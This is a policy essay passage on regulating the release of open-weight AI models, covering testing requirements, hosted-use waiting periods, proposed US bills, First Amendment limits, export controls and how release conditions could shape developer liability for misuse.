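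The safety rating has a different problem. If testers have shown that they can remove a system's safeguards, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. Hossain and colleagues removed the safeguards from every open model they tested, so almost all open models would fail. That might be right for Alder's model, but it would be a nuisance for the volunteers with their translation model. Toh and Jain also set no numerical boundaries between the tiers, so a regulator would still have to make most of the hard decisions.

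### Testing the model without its safeguards

The most useful condition is probably to require Alder to remove the refusals from a copy of its model and test that copy, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss. The results show roughly what capabilities a criminal would get on the day of release.

Even a good test describes the model only as it was on one date, before people find better ways to fine-tune it. Toh and Jain argue that a test of the original model doesn't transfer to its derivatives, because modifiers can merge it with other models or build agents around it. Testing a stripped copy covers the derivative that strangers are most likely to make, but not the others. Alder could leave a margin for this by declining to publish a model that only just passes.

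Outside testers would make the results more believable, since Alder has an interest in passing. But Partnership on AI warns that giving outsiders access can create risks if the developer manages it badly.

### Waiting for problems to appear in hosted use

Another proposal is for Alder to run the model as a hosted service for some months and publish the weights only when it has seen how people use it. This works well for accidents. Suppose the model sometimes recommends a lethal combination of drugs, with the same small probability *p* in each conversation. The chance of seeing no such mistake in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If Alder sees none, it can be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than the value that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately

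*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

After three million conversations without a lethal recommendation, Alder could be fairly confident that the rate is below one in a million. That would be reassuring for a small app, but if people held a billion conversations with published copies, there could still be up to about a thousand lethal recommendations.

The calculation assumes that Alder would notice each mistake and that later conversations resemble the earlier ones. Neither assumption holds for criminal use. A hosted service has filters and may report its users, so a careful criminal will stay away and wait for the weights. The hospital's lawyers would therefore learn little about what happened after release from six months without a known incident.

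Waiting also has a cost, and Learned Hand's formula can help to decide whether it is worth paying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Alder's model has a hidden ability that would raise the expected loss from publication to $50 million, and that three months of hosted use would reveal it half the time. Waiting then prevents an expected loss of

0.1 × 0.5 × $50 million = $2.5 million.

If the delay would cost Alder and its users $2 million, reasonable care requires Alder to wait. But if hosted use would reveal the ability only a quarter of the time, waiting saves $1.25 million, which is less than the delay would cost, so Alder may publish at once. Waiting also saves less if a rival is about to publish something just as dangerous, as happened with GPT-2.

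### Thresholds and Buytaert's two questions

A release rule based on testing needs a threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for dangerous abilities that trigger stronger precautions, and a rule could forbid open release of models that exceed them. Toh and Jain would give tests of these abilities the most weight in deciding which models may not be openly released, and would use training compute only as a rough minimum, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute.

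With a threshold, a developer at least knows in advance what it may publish. But the threshold is less precise than it looks, because test results depend on how hard the testers tried. A company that sets its own threshold can also raise it when a competitor gets ahead.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert sets a much higher bar for a government that wants to block a release. The two questions are whether the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and whether a ban would meaningfully reduce that danger instead of just moving access to another country or channel.

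"Catastrophic" here means mass casualties or something comparable, not ordinary fraud or product failure. The attack on one hospital would probably not qualify.

The second question, the more unusual of the two, would stop a government from banning an American model when people could download an equally dangerous foreign one. That is sensible, but if every government reasons this way, each can point to the others' releases and none ever blocks a release. A government could partly avoid this by asking what a ban would achieve if other countries adopted it too, though it would need some reason to expect that they would.

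Buytaert's test also requires clear evidence before release, when officials have only test results to go on. That standard suits a drastic step like a ban. It would be too demanding as a condition for making Alder run a test, and Buytaert does not propose it for that.

### Pre-release access and the bills in Congress

American developers already show some models to the government before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. As of October, the administration had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered.

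Thirty days is long enough for officials to run tests they have already prepared, including tests on a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, but too short to learn much from public use.

That summer, the government also showed how much it relies on a developer's continuing control. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its two most capable models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It restored them on 1 July. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the order would have achieved almost nothing.

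*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals now before Congress for a more formal system. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, would create a full licensing scheme. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
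- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, whereas the other two bills rely on independent verification organisations.

The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since July. The first version centred on audits, incident reports and published descriptions of models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors also wanted uniform national standards to replace differing state rules. Jay Obernolte, Trahan's Republican partner on that version, has not formally joined the new one.

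Buytaert once favoured something like drug approval for software but now prefers the system for cars, in which the government sets standards and manufacturers certify that they meet them. The MONITOR Act is closer to drug approval. Requiring approval before release suits open weights in one respect, because whoever approves the release has to get the decision right the first time. A regulator can suspend the licence for a hosted model if something goes wrong, but suspending the licence for published weights would leave every copy working.

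Senate leaders were discussing a further bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would let the federal government block releases and would impose a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a blocking decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. If the override covered ordinary negligence claims, the hospital patient could lose the right to sue Alder under state law and might get nothing in its place, since a federal duty of care doesn't necessarily let injured people sue.

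### What a government may forbid before publication

Any American rule that requires permission to publish weights will face a First Amendment challenge, though lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. Courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that AI safety laws generally don't raise a First Amendment problem. On this view, a law against transferring dangerous weights targets what the weights do, because they express nothing. Courts have repeatedly upheld similar restrictions on source code, which is much more expressive. Lawfare has also published the opposite argument, that a language model is a model of expression and has a clear claim to be "pure speech". If so, the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional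 test.

It is not settled law that limits on publishing code must face strict scrutiny, though *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as settled. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did. In 1999 a panel of another appeals court had struck down a licensing rule for encryption software, partly because the rule gave officials too much discretion and courts too little chance to check them. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling, and the government then relaxed its rules.

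Those cases suggest that the design of a licence may matter as much as whether weights count as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet they classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but would build speech protections into any licensing scheme. These could resemble the protections in a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship, which required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove its case there. The Senate draft would apparently leave it to the company to sue, which might not be enough if courts decide that weights are speech.

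*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A licensing requirement would be harder to defend than a state or federal law that lets Alder publish whenever it likes but makes it pay damages if it skipped a test and somebody gets hurt. Such a law could still be challenged, because damages can also discourage speech.

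### What a government can reach afterwards

Export controls work poorly once the weights are public. American export rules exclude "published" information that is generally available, as Lawfare explains in an article on AI and biology. A January 2025 rule on model weights expressly exempted open ones. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. The department moved to withdraw the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

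This creates an awkward incentive to publish weights. Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use a hosted model, while a company that publishes its weights can argue that the weights are no longer subject to export control. The government might reply that the upload is an unlicensed export, because the weights are not yet public when the upload begins. Congress could settle the point by expressly extending export controls to publication, but it would then face the First Amendment problem directly.

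Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For open weights, the best one is before publication. Afterwards, a government can still act against companies that host the model or sell access to it, but not against private copies. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could carry out a ban on open-weight models at all. A ban on commercial use seems feasible because businesses have lawyers and assets at risk, but the hospital's attacker would ignore it.

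Foreign releases weaken controls at every stage. The day after the government's order to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it. Lawfare presents this release as the market's response to the order. GLM-5.2 was only a partial substitute because it trailed the best closed models at hacking, but a criminal who could not use Anthropic's models had a free alternative by the weekend.

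Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that the US government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its Entity List and that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions, possibly including open weights. The Entity List restricts what Americans may supply to a listed company, so by itself it would not stop them from downloading that company's model. Chinese restrictions on open weights would limit access much more, but Moonshot AI was still publishing weights in November.

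### How release conditions could affect liability

Most simply, a legislature or court could link these conditions to compensation by treating compliance with them as evidence of reasonable care, as courts already do with industry safety standards. If Alder tested a stripped copy with reassuring results, it would have a good defence, but a jury could still find that it ignored some other danger.

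Government approval would not necessarily protect Alder either. In 2009 the US Supreme Court let a musician who had lost an arm sue a drug company over a warning label that federal regulators had approved. A year earlier it had barred most such claims over medical devices that regulators had approved in advance, because the statute on devices expressly overrode state requirements. If Congress creates licences for AI models, it should state whether a licence bars such lawsuits.

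A safe harbour would protect a developer from some or all claims if it met certain conditions. Ball's framework for private governance, for example, would let developers opt into certification by private bodies that the government supervises, in return for protection from claims over other people's misuse. Developers would know which claims they could face, and a small laboratory could publish without fearing a ruinous lawsuit, but injured people would bear any losses they could no longer recover from the developer.

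A safe harbour also gives developers little reason to do more than the rule requires. Under the Illinois bill, for example, a developer could largely qualify by publishing its own safety plans. A better safe harbour would require specified tests, cover only the kinds of harm those tests examined, and exclude any developer that hid a bad result. It would also need a compensation fund for victims.

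The opposite approach is to require developers to meet the conditions and hold them strictly liable if they don't. Alder could still publish a model that it had tested and found reasonably safe. If it published without the test and a criminal used the model for the kind of attack the test was meant to detect, Alder would be liable without further proof of carelessness. The table compares the three approaches in the hospital case.

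| Rule | Alder met the conditions | Alder skipped the stripped-model test |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | Probably not liable, but a jury may disagree | Probably careless |
| Safe harbour | Protected from the claim | Ordinary negligence claim |
| Strict liability for breach | Ordinary negligence claim | Liable without further proof of carelessness |

Under all three, the patient would normally still have to connect the attack to Alder's model. Strict liability for breach is easier to apply because a court can check fairly easily whether Alder ran a test, while the chance of a disaster is mostly guesswork. This rule would be harsh if the test would have found nothing, so a legislature might let Alder avoid liability by proving that a proper test would have supported the release. That puts the burden of proof on Alder, which failed to create the evidence.

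### Do the conditions protect the largest laboratories?

The main objection is that only rich companies could meet these conditions. *Responsibility follows control* warns that such a regime could shield the largest laboratories from competition without making anyone safer, and leave everyone else dependent on a few providers whose systems they cannot inspect. Toh and Jain concede that restricting the most capable models concentrates power. They would give access to vetted researchers and auditors, which reduces the problem, but somebody must still decide who qualifies.

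The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* makes the related complaint that restricting access through one provider may control only who can use an ability easily, while others find another way to get it. Toh and Jain largely accept this. They expect leaks and foreign releases to continue, and claim only that their tiers would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive. That might help the hospital, because an attacker with little money or skill may give up when the easy route closes.

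The usual reply to the concern that these duties would hurt competition is to limit them to the most capable models, which few small developers can afford to train. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Governments can also ease the burden on small developers by paying for the testing. British and American officials examined Kimi K3 before its weights were released, and they could do the same for a university's model.

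That reply works for tests but less well for a compulsory waiting period in which the developer hosts the model and watches for problems. A large company earns money from hosting during that time, but a university laboratory may have no hosted service, no staff to monitor one and no income to pay for the computers. If legislators want a hosted stage, they should let small developers use somebody else's service or accept more outside testing instead.
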